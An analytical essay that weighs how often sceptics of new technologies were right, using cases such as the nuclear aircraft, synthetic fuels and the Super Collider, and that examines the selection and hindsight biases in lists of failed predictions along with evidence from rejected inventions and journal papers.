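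The sceptics of 1948 were, if anything, too optimistic. They estimated that building a nuclear aircraft that flew would take fifteen years and a billion dollars, and the programme spent that much time and money without producing one. They were right about missiles, which could do the bomber's job by 1961. Whether a nuclear aircraft could have flown remains untested. The Atomic Energy Commission said the work on materials and shielding had helped the space programme, but admitted that nobody could calculate by how much.

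Meanwhile, one of the same commission's reactors powered the submarine USS *Nautilus*, which first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. A submarine can carry heavy shielding, and it gains more than an aircraft does from an engine that needs no air.

### Synthetic fuels

In 1979 the Iranian revolution sharply raised oil prices for the second time in six years. Bartlett's *Synfuel bandwagon* traces the American response to a memorandum that April proposing a $200 billion crash programme to make oil and gas from coal and shale rock. In July President Carter called for 2.5 million barrels a day by 1990. Congress set targets of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992, and in June 1980 it created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, with up to $88 billion to guarantee loans and prices for private plants.

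The critics attacked the economics of synthetic fuel. Few people said the technology could not work, since Germany had made fuel from coal during the Second World War and South Africa was still doing so. In *Synthetic Fuels*, Joskow and Pindyck questioned whether the government should subsidise particular fuels at all, arguing that consumers would pay heavily if officials, not companies, judged which new technologies made sense. The Federation of American Scientists argued in October 1979 that saving energy would probably cost far less than synthetic fuel, and set out a plan to save the equivalent of 6.5 million barrels of oil a day by 1990. Other analysts warned that oil prices might fall.

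During the Second World War the government had built a synthetic rubber industry in a few years, and the Carter administration cited this as a precedent for synthetic fuel. The Heritage Foundation's *The Carter Energy Plan* replied that Japan had cut off America's rubber supply and left no alternative, whereas synthetic fuel would have to compete with an existing oil industry.

Oil prices began to weaken in 1982, and companies withdrew. By early 1983 only two major plants were under construction, with a combined capacity equal to 32,000 barrels a day, according to Resources' *Synfuels* (1983). That was 6% of the 1987 target. The Congressional Research Service (1983) now thought 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day would be a major achievement. After four years, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation had financed two projects and lost two presidents to scandal, according to Time's *The Synthetic Fuels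 Corporation is mired in mismanagement*. Its chairman still thought it was "right on the verge" of success. Congress abolished the corporation in April 1986.

The economist Hans Landsberg, in *The Death of Synfuels* (Resources), blames the production targets more than the idea of synthetic fuels. A single plant making 50,000 barrels a day would have cost $3.5 to $4.5 billion, and nobody had built one, yet the 1987 target required ten. He thought Congress should have funded a few plants to find out what the fuel really cost, and wrote that abolishing the programme "could prove unwise."

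| Claim by the sceptics | Score |
|---|---|
| The targets are out of reach | Right |
| The fuel will cost more than oil | Right |
| Oil prices may fall | Right |
| The programme will waste tens of billions of dollars | Wrong, because Congress stopped it first |
| The plants will damage the environment | Hardly tested, because companies built so few |

Most of the money stayed in the Treasury, because price guarantees cost nothing unless a plant produces fuel. The main loss was a $1.5 billion loan that the Department of Energy had guaranteed for the Great Plains plant in North Dakota, whose private owners defaulted in 1985. The plant worked, and an electricity cooperative bought it cheaply in 1988 and made gas there for decades.

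### The Super Collider, which nobody can score

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be a ring of magnets 87 kilometres around, built underground near Waxahachie, Texas. It would have smashed protons together at about twenty times the energy of any machine then running, mainly to find the Higgs boson, which physicists expected to exist because of their theory of why other particles have mass. The estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $11 billion in 1993, partly because of inflation. Congress cancelled the project that October, after the government had spent about $2 billion and contractors had dug about a quarter of the tunnel.

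Some of the best-known critics were physicists. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied solids, told Congress that particle physics was no more fundamental than other fields and that its discoveries were unlikely to help them. On this view, the money would do more good in smaller laboratories. Biologists were making the same objection to the genome project, but Congress funded that project and cancelled the collider.

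Both sides can cite later results. In 2012 CERN, the European physics laboratory, found the Higgs boson with a collider running at a fifth of the Super Collider's planned energy, so the Super Collider would almost certainly have found it too, perhaps a decade earlier. CERN has since found no particle that the existing theory did not predict, and critics can take this as a sign that the larger machine would have found little else. Defenders can answer that it would have searched at energies CERN has never reached. Anderson's side cannot show that the money did more good elsewhere, because Congress was cutting the deficit and did not set the savings aside for other research.

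The government also cancelled the nuclear aircraft, but only after the programme had missed its own deadlines for a decade and missiles had taken over its purpose. Anyone could check the synthetic fuel programme against its dated targets and the public price of oil. The Super Collider's critics correctly predicted that it would cost more than planned, but the project ended before anyone could test their main claim, that the physics would not be worth the price.

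Anyone counting doubted projects should leave such a case unscored, then check how much the result changes if it counts as a success or as a failure.

### Breakthroughs, reviewed later

These failures are hand-picked, so we can't use them to estimate a failure rate. Annual magazine lists of promising technologies are closer to a complete sample. *MIT Technology Review* has named ten "breakthrough technologies" a year for 25 years. MIT's *Flipping Flops* introduces an opinion piece that the magazine published in January 2026 about why some of these breakthroughs failed and how to rescue them. The piece is based on a course by Fábio Duarte and James Scott.

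The lists for four years show how mixed the results have been:

| List | Failed | Why | Succeeded, from the same list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Light-field cameras, which let people refocus a photograph after taking it | Low resolution, while phone cameras kept improving | Nanopore DNA sequencing |
| 2013 | Baxter, a cheap factory robot | Too imprecise for many factory jobs, and too few buyers | Deep learning |
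| 2015 | Project Loon, internet service from balloons | Google's parent company could not get the cost low enough | Apple Pay |
| 2016 | An "app store" for people's DNA data | Little demand | Reusable rockets |

The roboticist Rodney Brooks founded the company that made Baxter. Three of the four failed projects produced devices that worked but cost too much or drew too little demand. Videotex and synthetic fuels failed for the same reasons.

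These examples do not give a failure rate, and neither does a course that looks for flops. To calculate the rate, someone would have to set scoring rules and apply them to all 250 or so entries. Funk (2019), in *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, complains that such magazines often forecast essentially the same technology under a new name, so one failure could be counted several times. Even a rate based on every entry would cover only technologies that experts had praised, not ones they had doubted.

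Funk gives nanotechnology as an example of a false hope. The US National Science Foundation forecast in 2001 that it would be worth $1 trillion by 2015, and Funk compares this with a market of far less than $5 billion for graphene and carbon nanotubes. This comparison exaggerates how far the forecast missed, because it also covered computer chips, drugs and other products.

### Could a reader at the time have told them apart?

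The same objections turn up on both sides:

| Objection | A failure that drew it | A success that drew it |
|---|---|---|
| Households will not use it enough to justify the price | Videotex | Home computers |
| Nobody has run the process at full scale | Synthetic fuels | Penicillin |
| It will take longer and cost more than promised | Nuclear aircraft | Genome project |
| A rival method will overtake it | Nuclear aircraft (missiles) | Penicillin (chemical synthesis) |
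| Do the basic research first | Nuclear aircraft | Genome project |
| The money would do more good elsewhere | Synthetic fuels | Genome project |

A reader could not have told from these sentences alone, with the names removed, which projects would fail. Funk's article shows the same difficulty. He doubted both the hyperloop, a scheme for firing passenger pods through near-airless tubes, and electric cars, citing high costs in each case. The leading hyperloop company closed in 2023. Electric cars now make up more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide, and Tesla, whose losses he stressed, has made a profit every year since 2020.

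The evidence behind the objections differed, and some of it was public. By 1957 anyone could see that the nuclear aircraft's first flight had been about five years away for ten years. But penicillin yields were rising, and the cost of sequencing DNA was falling. Sponsors also responded differently to the same advice. The genome project's planners postponed the expensive part, while the Air Force kept trying to fly early and Congress kept its fuel targets until late 1984.

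These signs would not always have worked. In early 1986, after the slump, the home computer looked much like videotex. The contrasts also come from a handful of cases whose outcomes are known, so they are hypotheses to test on a larger sample.

Brooks offers a simpler test in IEEE Spectrum's *The Rodney Brooks Rules for Predicting a Technology’s Commercial Success*. If nobody has demonstrated a technology in a laboratory, it is a long way off, and if only prototypes exist, it is still distant. The test works for the nuclear aircraft, which never got beyond engines on the ground. It would have been too pessimistic for penicillin, which went from eight mice to mass production in about four years. It could not have predicted the failure of synthetic fuels or videotex in the United States, because both had already run at scale in other countries. They failed because they cost more than people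 would pay.

### An idea that came back

In 1981 an association of newspaper editors asked designers to imagine newspapers after the year 2000. Roger Fidler, a designer at Knight-Ridder, described a portable flat screen on which people would read the news. He recalls in Digital Riptide's *An oral history of the epic collision between journalism and digital technology* that the editor of Viewtron called this a "nutball idea" that would never happen. If his memory is accurate, the editor said this while staking his own career on another doubtful technology.

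Apple released the iPad in 2010. By then the web also offered most of what Viewtron had sold, including news, banking, shopping and messages, on machines people had bought for other reasons. American online retail sales reached $70 billion almost twenty years after Viewtron's launch, which is why Poynter calls Viewtron the "right idea; wrong decade." Oil from shale also came back and became a huge American industry after 2010, but the method is different. Companies now fracture rock that already holds liquid oil, whereas the plants of the 1980s tried to cook oil out of solid rock.

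When a failed technology later returns, whether its sceptics were right depends on when they are judged. In April 1986 newspaper executives were delighted that videotex had failed, and the Los Angeles Times' *Old Demons at Bay* reported that newspapers still took about 27% of all advertising, as they had in 1980. Their relief was justified for more than a decade, until online advertising took most of that revenue. An investor in Viewtron would still have lost everything, even after holding on for another ten years.

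## How collections of wrong predictions mislead

Most people know past sceptics only from lists of their worst predictions. The best-known collection is *The Experts Speak* (1984) by Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky, which made Ken Olsen's remark about home computers famous. Ralph Nader's newspaper column *Navasky's Satire*, from the early 1980s, describes how Navasky gathered material by starting an "Institute of Expertology" and inviting the public to send it examples of failed expertise. He didn't ask for examples of experts who had been right. Random House's page for the book promotes an expanded edition as "now more error-filled than ever." The bookseller Powell's advertises thousands of mistakes, all footnoted. Olsen's remark had a footnote too, but a footnote shows only that somebody printed the remark.

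A columnist in *Jewish World Review* cites the book when telling readers to be "very skeptical" of experts, and Bauer (2012), in *Erroneous Expert Judgments*, recommends it to readers of a journal about subjects that most scientists reject. But the book doesn't show that experts lean towards doubt, because it also includes examples of misplaced confidence, such as a surgeon's opinion that smoking is good for people.

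The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke tried to explain such errors as well as collect them. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), he described "failures of nerve," in which an expert has the facts he needs but will not accept where they lead. One chapter, reprinted on a blog as Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), gives the example of the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who "proved" that flight was impossible when others had already published the basic facts of aeronautics. Clarke was open about his focus on failures. Another chapter, in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017), recommends studying the successes of past prophets but adds that "it is even more instructive to see where they have failed." Crichton's *The Shape of the Future*, a 1963 review of the book, called past predictions "unaccountably timid," but cases chosen because they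 failed cannot support that general conclusion.

### Starting from the successes

People who collect wrong predictions usually start with a technology that succeeded and look for someone who doubted it. Thousands of people commented on the telephone and the aeroplane, so the search rarely fails. Quartz is unusually open about this selection in its list of fifteen technologies that people once dismissed. It distinguishes them from "ordinary failed inventions" because their principles were sound from the beginning. But videotex also rested on sound principles, and American households still refused to pay for it.

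According to *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), writers of success stories choose both which few successes to describe and which feature of them to emphasise. In the paper's illustration, only 6 of 17 successes have a certain feature, and things with that feature fail more often than they succeed. A writer can still pick five successes, four of which have the feature. In lists of wrong predictions, the feature is that an expert ridiculed the technology.

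The same researchers tested whether readers allow for such selection. They showed some participants five billion-dollar start-ups, each with a founder who had graduated from college, and showed others the same five companies, each with a co-founder who had dropped out. Participants then chose between an unnamed graduate and an unnamed dropout, and won a dollar if the person they chose had founded a billion-dollar company. The analysis included only participants who had confirmed that they knew the examples were selected. Among those who had seen graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who had seen dropouts and 47% of a group who had seen no examples. Knowing about the selection did not cancel its effect, though these were online workers playing for small stakes, and someone who knew the industry might be harder to sway.

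A sample made up only of successes can be informative if it is representative of all successes and the reader knows how common the feature being studied is among new technologies in general. If experts had doubted 60% of a fair sample of successes but only 40% of all new technologies, doubt would be a good sign. Lists of dismissals provide neither figure. A quick test of any collection is whether its rule for choosing cases could have included a technology that failed.

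### Failures that nobody sees

People see too few failures even when they aren't compiling a list. Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, describes how the organisational researcher Jerker Denrell came to study this. A seminar speaker praised serial entrepreneurs for persisting and winning support when most people were sceptical. Denrell reflected that the same traits were "necessary in order to fail spectacularly," since someone who gives up early loses little. Companies that fail also close or change course, so less information about them survives.

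Denrell's paper *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) shows that a risky practice that makes no difference to performance across all organisations can look beneficial among those that survive.

An invented simulation shows how this happens. Imagine 3,200 companies that start with $6 million each and toss a fair coin once a year for four years. The 1,600 cautious companies win or lose $1 million on each toss. The 1,600 bold companies, which press on with projects that most people doubt, win or lose $3 million. A company that reaches zero closes. If the coins fall exactly as the odds predict, the companies end up like this:

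| After four years | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0 | 600 |
| Still open | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| With $12 million or more | 0 | 500 |
| Average of those still open | $6 million | $9.6 million |
| Average of all, counting the closed ones as zero | $6 million | $6 million |

Boldness did not raise the average company's value. But anyone who looked only at the companies still open would conclude that it raised their value by 60%, and all of the 500 richest could say they had ignored doubters.

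These 500 succeeded only by luck, because the simulation doesn't include skill. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show in *When More Selection Is Worse* that even when skill matters, making selection stricter can, past some point, lower the average skill of the survivors. This happens when luck is occasionally extreme, because the most extreme results then come mostly from luck. The most spectacular successes may therefore be poor evidence of whether it was wise to ignore sceptics.

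Researchers can detect missing failures by starting with a complete sample, such as a register of companies or a file of grant applications, and checking which companies or projects have disappeared.

### Sceptics who make good quotations

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock scored the forecasts of hundreds of experts. In Cato Unbound's account of the study, the better forecasters often used words such as "although," "but" and "however." Such people are harder to quote. A sceptic who wrote that aircraft would probably carry few passengers for twenty years, although better engines might change that, is unlikely to appear in a collection of wrong predictions. These collections therefore over-represent overconfident sceptics, whose judgement was probably worse than average.

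Editing can make a remark seem more foolish than it was. Navasky's samples included the 1956 statement by Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, that space travel was "utter bilge." *Time* reported more of his remarks, in which he doubted that anyone would pay for it and thought the money would teach us more about the universe if spent on astronomical equipment. He was wrong about the funding, but his point about astronomical equipment is much harder to refute.

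Compilers sometimes mistake satire for sincere prediction. Mental Floss' *8 Skeptical Early Reactions to Revolutionary Inventions* includes an 1876 *New York Times* editorial warning that the telephone might be a device of "the enemies of the Republic," meant to keep people at home and ruin the coming Centennial celebration. The editorial also describes the Prince of Monaco tearing his hair in the back room of his gambling palace, so it was surely satire.

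The standard illustration of survivorship bias, the error of judging from survivors alone, has a similar problem. In the usual story, the wartime statistician Abraham Wald studied the bullet holes in returning bombers and advised armouring the places without any, because planes hit there had not come back. One Useful Thing's *When Survivorship Bias meets Superstitious Learning* points out that Wald's report contains mathematics but not that story, and that someone made the famous picture of the bomber for Wikipedia in 2016.

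Besides reading the whole passage, it helps to look up the person's other predictions, since someone who made many sensible forecasts may be known only for one that was wrong.

### What hindsight adds

Even an accurate and complete quotation looks more foolish to a reader who knows what happened. The standard evidence is *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, reprinted as Fischhoff (2003). Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes without knowing the result. Fischhoff told each of four other groups that a different one of these outcomes had happened, so three of them received false information.

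Students who didn't know the outcome gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning on average. Those who heard that the British had won gave them 57.2%. Fischhoff ran the experiment on four events, two of them with two sets of students, and then changed the instructions in two follow-ups:

| What students who knew an outcome had to do | Cases where that outcome seemed likelier than it did to students who didn't know | Average increase |
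|---|---|---|
| Estimate the chances | 24 of 24 | 10.8 points |
| Answer as if they did not know | 13 of 16 | 9.2 points |
| Guess what uninformed students had answered | 14 of 16 | 8.7 points |

The first result may not be an error, since Fischhoff notes that learning who won can teach people something about such wars. The other two are more troubling, because students could not ignore the outcome when he told them to. Readers of old predictions do something close to the third task when they judge how things must have looked to someone who did not know the outcome.

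Knowing the outcome also changed which facts students thought important. The account stated that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who heard that the British had won rated this 5.78 out of 7 for relevance, against 4.11 from those who heard that the Gurkhas had won. Because we know the telephone succeeded, we likewise find the early signs of its success obvious and the signs that it would fail trivial.

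People can also misremember their own predictions. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students to estimate the odds of various outcomes before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. About three-quarters remembered giving higher odds than they really had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The groups were small, but the result is a reason to doubt people who say decades later that they always believed in an invention.

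Attempts to repeat the 1975 study have given mixed results, with one success and two failures listed in FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications. The success, with 890 participants, found a medium-sized effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found no reliable difference, and only a small effect of 0.12 after pooling all the comparisons. The other failure looks like an earlier version of the same Brazilian study. Some hindsight bias may also reflect useful learning. According to *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a 2023 study found that the bias appeared together with better estimates for new items.

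In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reviewed the later research and concluded that the bias appears in many kinds of experiments and real settings, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect. Helping them reconstruct past perspectives might work. For an old prediction, that means listing what was on sale, what it cost and which rivals looked promising before deciding whether the sceptic was foolish.

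### Winners who write the history

Sony's chairman Akio Morita recalled in his memoir, *Made in Japan*, that "nobody liked the idea" of the Walkman and that his marketing staff said it would not sell. Mental Floss includes the story in its list with only his word as evidence. He may be right, but the story flatters him for overruling the doubters, and the engineers and salespeople did not publish memoirs of their own. The familiar history of penicillin developed in a similar way, while two institutions competed for the credit.

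Collections of wrong predictions tend to leave out the promoters' own doubts. Martin Cooper, who built an early mobile phone and is often called its father, said in 1981 that cellular phones would "absolutely not replace local wire systems" because they would never be cheap enough. Mental Floss does include him, but someone who was both a visionary and a sceptic doesn't fit a story that sets the two against each other.

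Outcomes also change the words people use for the same behaviour. Denrell told Krakovsky that people call a decision visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it turns out badly. Rosenzweig's *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (2007) gives the example of Dell, which topped *Fortune*'s ranking of the most admired companies in February 2005. Two years later, after its results had slumped, the press blamed complacency and hubris. People likewise call caution a "failure of nerve" when a project succeeds and prudence when it collapses.

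A reader can check for this by looking for letters, minutes or budgets from before the success, and for an account by someone who gained nothing from it.

### Verdicts that make themselves true

One distortion favours sceptics, because a project they stop can never prove them wrong. Rasmusen (1992) explains that estimates of profit contain errors, so projects that look unusually good will on average disappoint, and projects that look unusually bad would on average do better than expected. A firm discovers its disappointments because it builds those projects, but it rejects the bad-looking ones and never finds out which would have been profitable.

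According to Quartz, General Motors leased its 1990s electric car, the EV1, in California but never sold it, and later recalled and crushed the cars. That showed that General Motors didn't want to continue, but not how many people would have bought an EV1.

A prediction should therefore be left unscored if the sceptic could stop the project and nobody else could afford to continue it. Rejected projects that found another backer are far more informative.

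### Success redefined afterwards

Someone who collects wrong predictions can also decide what counts as success after seeing the result. Quartz counts the electric car as a success, although by its own account the first practical ones appeared in the 1880s and 1890s, and petrol cars dominated for most of the twentieth century. An investor who rejected electric cars in 1910 would have been right for decades.

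Vague predictions make this easier. Only two of the fourteen dismissals in the strategy+business list set a time limit. The film executive Darryl Zanuck said television would lose its audience within six months, and the economist Paul Krugman wrote that by about 2005 everyone would see that the internet mattered no more to the economy than the fax machine. Defenders can be just as vague. The article notes that the metaverse has already had several names, including "the spatial web," expects the name to change again, and cites an estimate that it may need decades, so it is hard to say what would count as failure. Nader quotes the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's plea to Herman Kahn, who forecast many decades ahead, to "come back into this century so we can judge you."

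The choice of market can also affect whether a prediction counts as wrong. In 2007 Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win significant market share. To show he was wrong, Mental Floss cites the iPhone's share of American smartphones in December 2014, which was almost 48%. Its worldwide share was then about a fifth. Ballmer was wrong by either measure, but the choice would matter in a closer case.

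Some entries are safety warnings, not predictions of failure. In 1965 a Pennsylvania official called the skateboard an extremely hazardous fad, and in 1930 a traffic authority worried that drivers with car radios would not hear sirens. The popularity of skateboards and car radios doesn't show that either was safe. A 1939 study of taxi accidents tested the worry about radios and found that they made no difference.

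Sceptics also change their arguments after the event. *Book review expert political judgment* (2019) lists excuses that Tetlock collected from experts, including that they were almost right, or wrong for the right reasons. Both sides can avoid this by writing down what will count as success, by what date and in which market, before looking at the result.

### Collections of flops

Steven Schnaars' *Megamistakes* (1989) makes the opposite case to *The Experts Speak*, describing technologies that forecasters expected to grow quickly and that disappointed them. The book is weak evidence that excitement is a bad sign, because a product had to attract excitement before it could disappoint so publicly, and products that did as well as expected make dull stories. Publishers Weekly makes a similar complaint in its review of *Future Babble*, Dan Gardner's book about experts' failed forecasts. Gardner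 argues that people celebrate successful predictions and forget the wrong ones, and the reviewer suggests he should have remembered more of the accurate ones.

Denrell and Kovács (2015), in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, measured how small a share of all cases such collections cover. They tracked 662,868 words that first appeared in the *New York Times* after 1989, as a stand-in for new ideas and products. "iPod" rose and stayed, while "Napster" rose and fell. Most words did neither, and only 3.28% reached ten mentions in a year. The sample includes misspellings, which lower that figure, but Denrell and Kovács kept them to avoid deciding afterwards which words had ever had a chance of catching on.

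Their simulations also show that when only former crazes are studied, growth in one period appears to cause growth in the next even when it has no effect. This happens because every former craze had to grow to become popular, so growth at each early stage was followed by more growth. Someone who studies only famous flops never sees the products whose hype faded at once, and could easily conclude that hype feeds on itself and then collapses.

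Comparing the number of entries in a book of wrong dismissals with the number in a book of flops does not show how often sceptics or enthusiasts are right, because each number depends on how long the book's compilers kept looking.

### What an extreme case proves

Defenders of the lists can reply that they never meant to estimate how often sceptics are wrong. Newcomb was a distinguished scientist who was confident and wrong, and his example is a sound reply to anyone who treats an expert's confident dismissal as proof.

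Clarke claimed much more. His first law, according to *Arthur C Clarke's three laws of forecasting*, is that when a distinguished but elderly scientist states that something is impossible, "he is very probably wrong." This is a claim about how often such scientists are wrong, so checking it requires counting the correct dismissals too. If the fourteen remarks in the magazine's list came from 28 confident dismissals, experts were wrong half the time, but if they came from 14,000, experts were wrong once in a thousand.

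Individual cases can also show how a bad argument works. Newcomb reasoned from the materials, machinery and forces then known, and engineers soon had lighter engines. Readers can check whether a new dismissal depends on a limit that engineers are already overcoming.

How much a list of wrong predictions should change someone's mind depends on what they believed before. One good case should be enough for a person who thought a confident expert could not be mistaken. But someone who already expected such experts to be wrong one time in twenty would expect plenty of embarrassing quotations, and would learn little from seeing fourteen of them.

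## How often rejected inventions, papers and start-ups succeeded

The Canadian Innovation Centre kept a record of every idea it judged, so its files include the failed ideas that lists of wrong predictions leave out. It evaluated more than 13,000 projects between 1976 and 2000. Its clients were mostly people working alone, who had spent an average of about 6,600 Canadian dollars on an idea before submitting it.

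An analyst, usually an engineer, spent five to seven hours on each idea and avoided personal contact with the inventor. The analyst marked the idea as very good, moderate or critically flawed on each of the centre's 37 questions, then chose an overall grade from A to E by judgement, without a formula. Colleagues challenged the grade at a meeting before the centre sent its report.

Åstebro and Koehler matched these grades with two telephone surveys of inventors. The first covered clients from 1989 to 1993, had a 75% response rate and left 559 ideas for analysis. The second covered 1994 to 2001, had a response rate of about 61% and left 465. An idea counted as a success if the inventor had ever sold it or a later version of it.

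| Grade and advice | Ideas, 1989–93 | Reached the market | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Reached the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: develop it | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B: may go forward, but collect more data | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
| C: go forward, but expect modest returns | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D: doubtful, do not develop further | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E: stop | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |

In the first period, the analysts told the inventors of the 411 ideas graded D or E to stop. Fifteen of those ideas (3.6%) reached the market, compared with 45 of the 148 ideas the analysts encouraged (30%). Overall, 60 of the 559 ideas (about 11%) reached the market, so the rejected ideas succeeded a third as often as the average idea and an eighth as often as the encouraged ones.

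Yet those 15 ideas were a quarter of the 60 successes, so a journalist who interviewed only the successful inventors would have found that experts had told one in four of them to give up. The journalist would have missed the 396 discouraged ideas that never sold and the 103 ideas that the analysts encouraged but that failed.

Many of the successes were also modest. Among ideas that reached the market, the median return on the inventor's investment was 26% for grades A and B together, −13% for grade C and −29% for the few graded D. Returns varied enormously, but the typical inventor who ignored the advice and reached the market would have been better off following it.

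The second period looks much worse for the analysts. They discouraged 389 of the 465 ideas, and 40 ideas succeeded in all. The table's percentages imply that the analysts had discouraged about 26 of those 40. Åstebro and Koehler's accuracy figure of 81.1%, or 377 correct verdicts, gives the same result. If *s* encouraged ideas succeeded, then 40 − *s* discouraged ideas succeeded and the other 349 + *s* failed as predicted, which makes 349 + 2*s* correct verdicts. Since that total is 377, *s* is 14, and the other 26 successes came from discouraged ideas.

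Only 6.7% of the ideas that experts had told inventors to drop led to sales, but these made up 65% of all the ideas that led to sales.

### Why strict judges produce more doubted winners

Bayes' rule, the formula for turning a conditional probability around, connects these two rates:

success rate of the doubted = doubted share of successes × base rate ÷ doubted share of all cases

For 1989–93 this gives 25% × 10.7% ÷ 73.5%, or 3.6%. For 1994–2001 it gives 65% × 8.6% ÷ 83.7%, or 6.7%.

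By the formula, doubted ideas succeed less often than ideas overall whenever they make up a smaller share of the successes than of all ideas. The analysts doubted 65% of the successes but 84% of all the ideas. If they had randomly chosen the same number of ideas to discourage, they would have doubted about 84% of the successes.

A judge can reject more ideas that later succeed simply by becoming stricter. Suppose the analysts of 1989–93 had given every idea the same grade but had also told inventors with a C to stop. They would have discouraged 493 ideas, or 88%. The share of successful ideas that they had discouraged would have risen from 25% to 52%, and the success rate of discouraged ideas from 3.6% to 6.3%. They would look much worse in a collection of anecdotes, although they would have ranked the ideas as before.

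Strictness explains only part of the change between the two periods. If the later analysts had been as good as the earlier ones at telling good ideas from bad, discouraging 84% of the ideas would have meant discouraging about 44% of the successes. Instead they discouraged 65%. Their grades were less accurate: encouraged ideas succeeded 2.8 times as often as discouraged ones, compared with eight times as often before, and ideas graded C did slightly better than those graded B. Chance may account for some of this, since there were only 40 successes.

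Åstebro and Koehler's accuracy rates don't show this decline. The analysts judged 79% of the ideas correctly in the first period and 81% in the second, but someone who predicted that every idea would fail would have been right 89% and 91% of the time. When most ideas fail, a forecaster can be accurate without much skill by doubting all of them, but those doubts don't help anyone choose between two ideas.

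### Which doubts predicted failure

The analysts' answers to the separate questions show which objections were worth listening to. Åstebro and Koehler looked for the questions that best predicted sales in the first period, and a statistical procedure kept four out of 34:

- Would the idea be more profitable than other investments?
- How uncertain was the remaining development?
- Did it work better than the alternatives?
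- Could the inventor protect it with patents or secrecy?

A formula using only these four questions classified 80.5% of the ideas correctly, slightly better than the analysts. The analysts also weighed factors such as the product's appearance and the cost of tooling, which did not improve the predictions. But the formula's accuracy fell to 66% on the later ideas, well below the analysts' 81%, so the four questions are not a reliable checklist for other times and places.

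Being outsiders with no stake in the ideas may have helped the analysts. In *A Statistical Assessment of a Process To Evaluate the Commercial Success*, a University of Waterloo thesis on the same programme, Sampson found that they predicted success better than research managers do for their own projects.

### Whether the advice caused the failures

The 3.6% would be too low if many inventors gave up because the analysts told them to. Åstebro and Koehler's evidence that the advice had only a small effect comes from Åstebro and Chen, who estimated how likely each idea was to reach the market on its merits, then how much the advice changed the outcome for ideas of similar quality.

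This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody assigned the advice at random and the estimate depends on measuring quality correctly. But the advice would have needed a very large effect to account for the whole gap. If the discouraged ideas of 1989–93 had been as good as the encouraged ones, about 125 of them could have reached the market. Fifteen did, so the advice would have had to stop about 110 viable products, nearly twice as many as reached the market from the entire sample.

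The advice also seems to have been worth its cost. Astebro and Bernhardt (1999), in *The Social Rate of Return to Canada's Inventor's Assistance Program*, estimated that the programme earned society a return of between 36% and 70%. Its fees covered only about half its costs.

### Papers that journals turned down

Scientific journals also reject most of the papers they receive, but authors can usually submit them elsewhere, so researchers can track what happens to them. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* describes how Kyle Siler of the University of Toronto and his colleagues followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. The journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, most without sending them to outside reviewers. Other journals later published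 757 of the rejected papers.

On average, the editors chose well. The 62 accepted papers received more citations than the 757 rejected papers published elsewhere, and rejected papers that had been sent to reviewers received more than those the editors had turned down at once. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

The journals rejected 94% of all submissions, so their rejection of the 14 most cited papers doesn't prove that experts cannot recognise the best work. If the editors had drawn 62 papers at random from the 819 that eventually appeared somewhere, they would have expected to pick just one of the top 14, and they would have picked none about one time in three. Rejecting all 14 is therefore consistent with editors having no ability to spot the most cited papers, but it is also quite likely if they had a little. It certainly doesn't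 show that they were more inclined to reject those papers than others.

The averages are stronger evidence because they rest on hundreds of papers, but publication in a famous journal brings a paper readers, and so citations, whatever its merits. Comparisons among the rejected papers are less affected by this problem, and they also support the editors' judgement. Citations are an imperfect measure of importance, and an editor may reject an excellent paper without being sceptical of it, because it belongs in a specialist journal.

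Results are similar in other fields. In economics, authors usually post drafts before publication, so researchers can follow a paper whether or not a journal accepts it. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes work by Card and DellaVigna, who found that papers with better reviews were more likely to be among the 2% most cited in their journal. Even among rejected papers, those with better reviews were later cited more. In ecology, *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* compares rejected manuscripts with the typical paper in the journal that eventually published them. The rejected manuscripts did worse at 93% of journals, and on average had only 40% as many citations.

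The best evidence against reviewers comes from machine learning. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes reviewers' scores for both rejected and accepted papers. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, analysed all 36,113 submissions from 2017 to 2025, of which the conference accepted 26% to 33% each year. His preferred measure of how much a paper changed the direction of research uses the citation network to give each paper two positions, one based on the work that led to it and the other on the work that followed. The further apart the two positions are, the more the paper counts as having changed the direction of research.

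Reviewers' scores had essentially no correlation with this measure (at most 0.005), and accepted and rejected papers had nearly identical averages on it. If that is right, the reviewers' doubts gave no indication of which papers would redirect the field.

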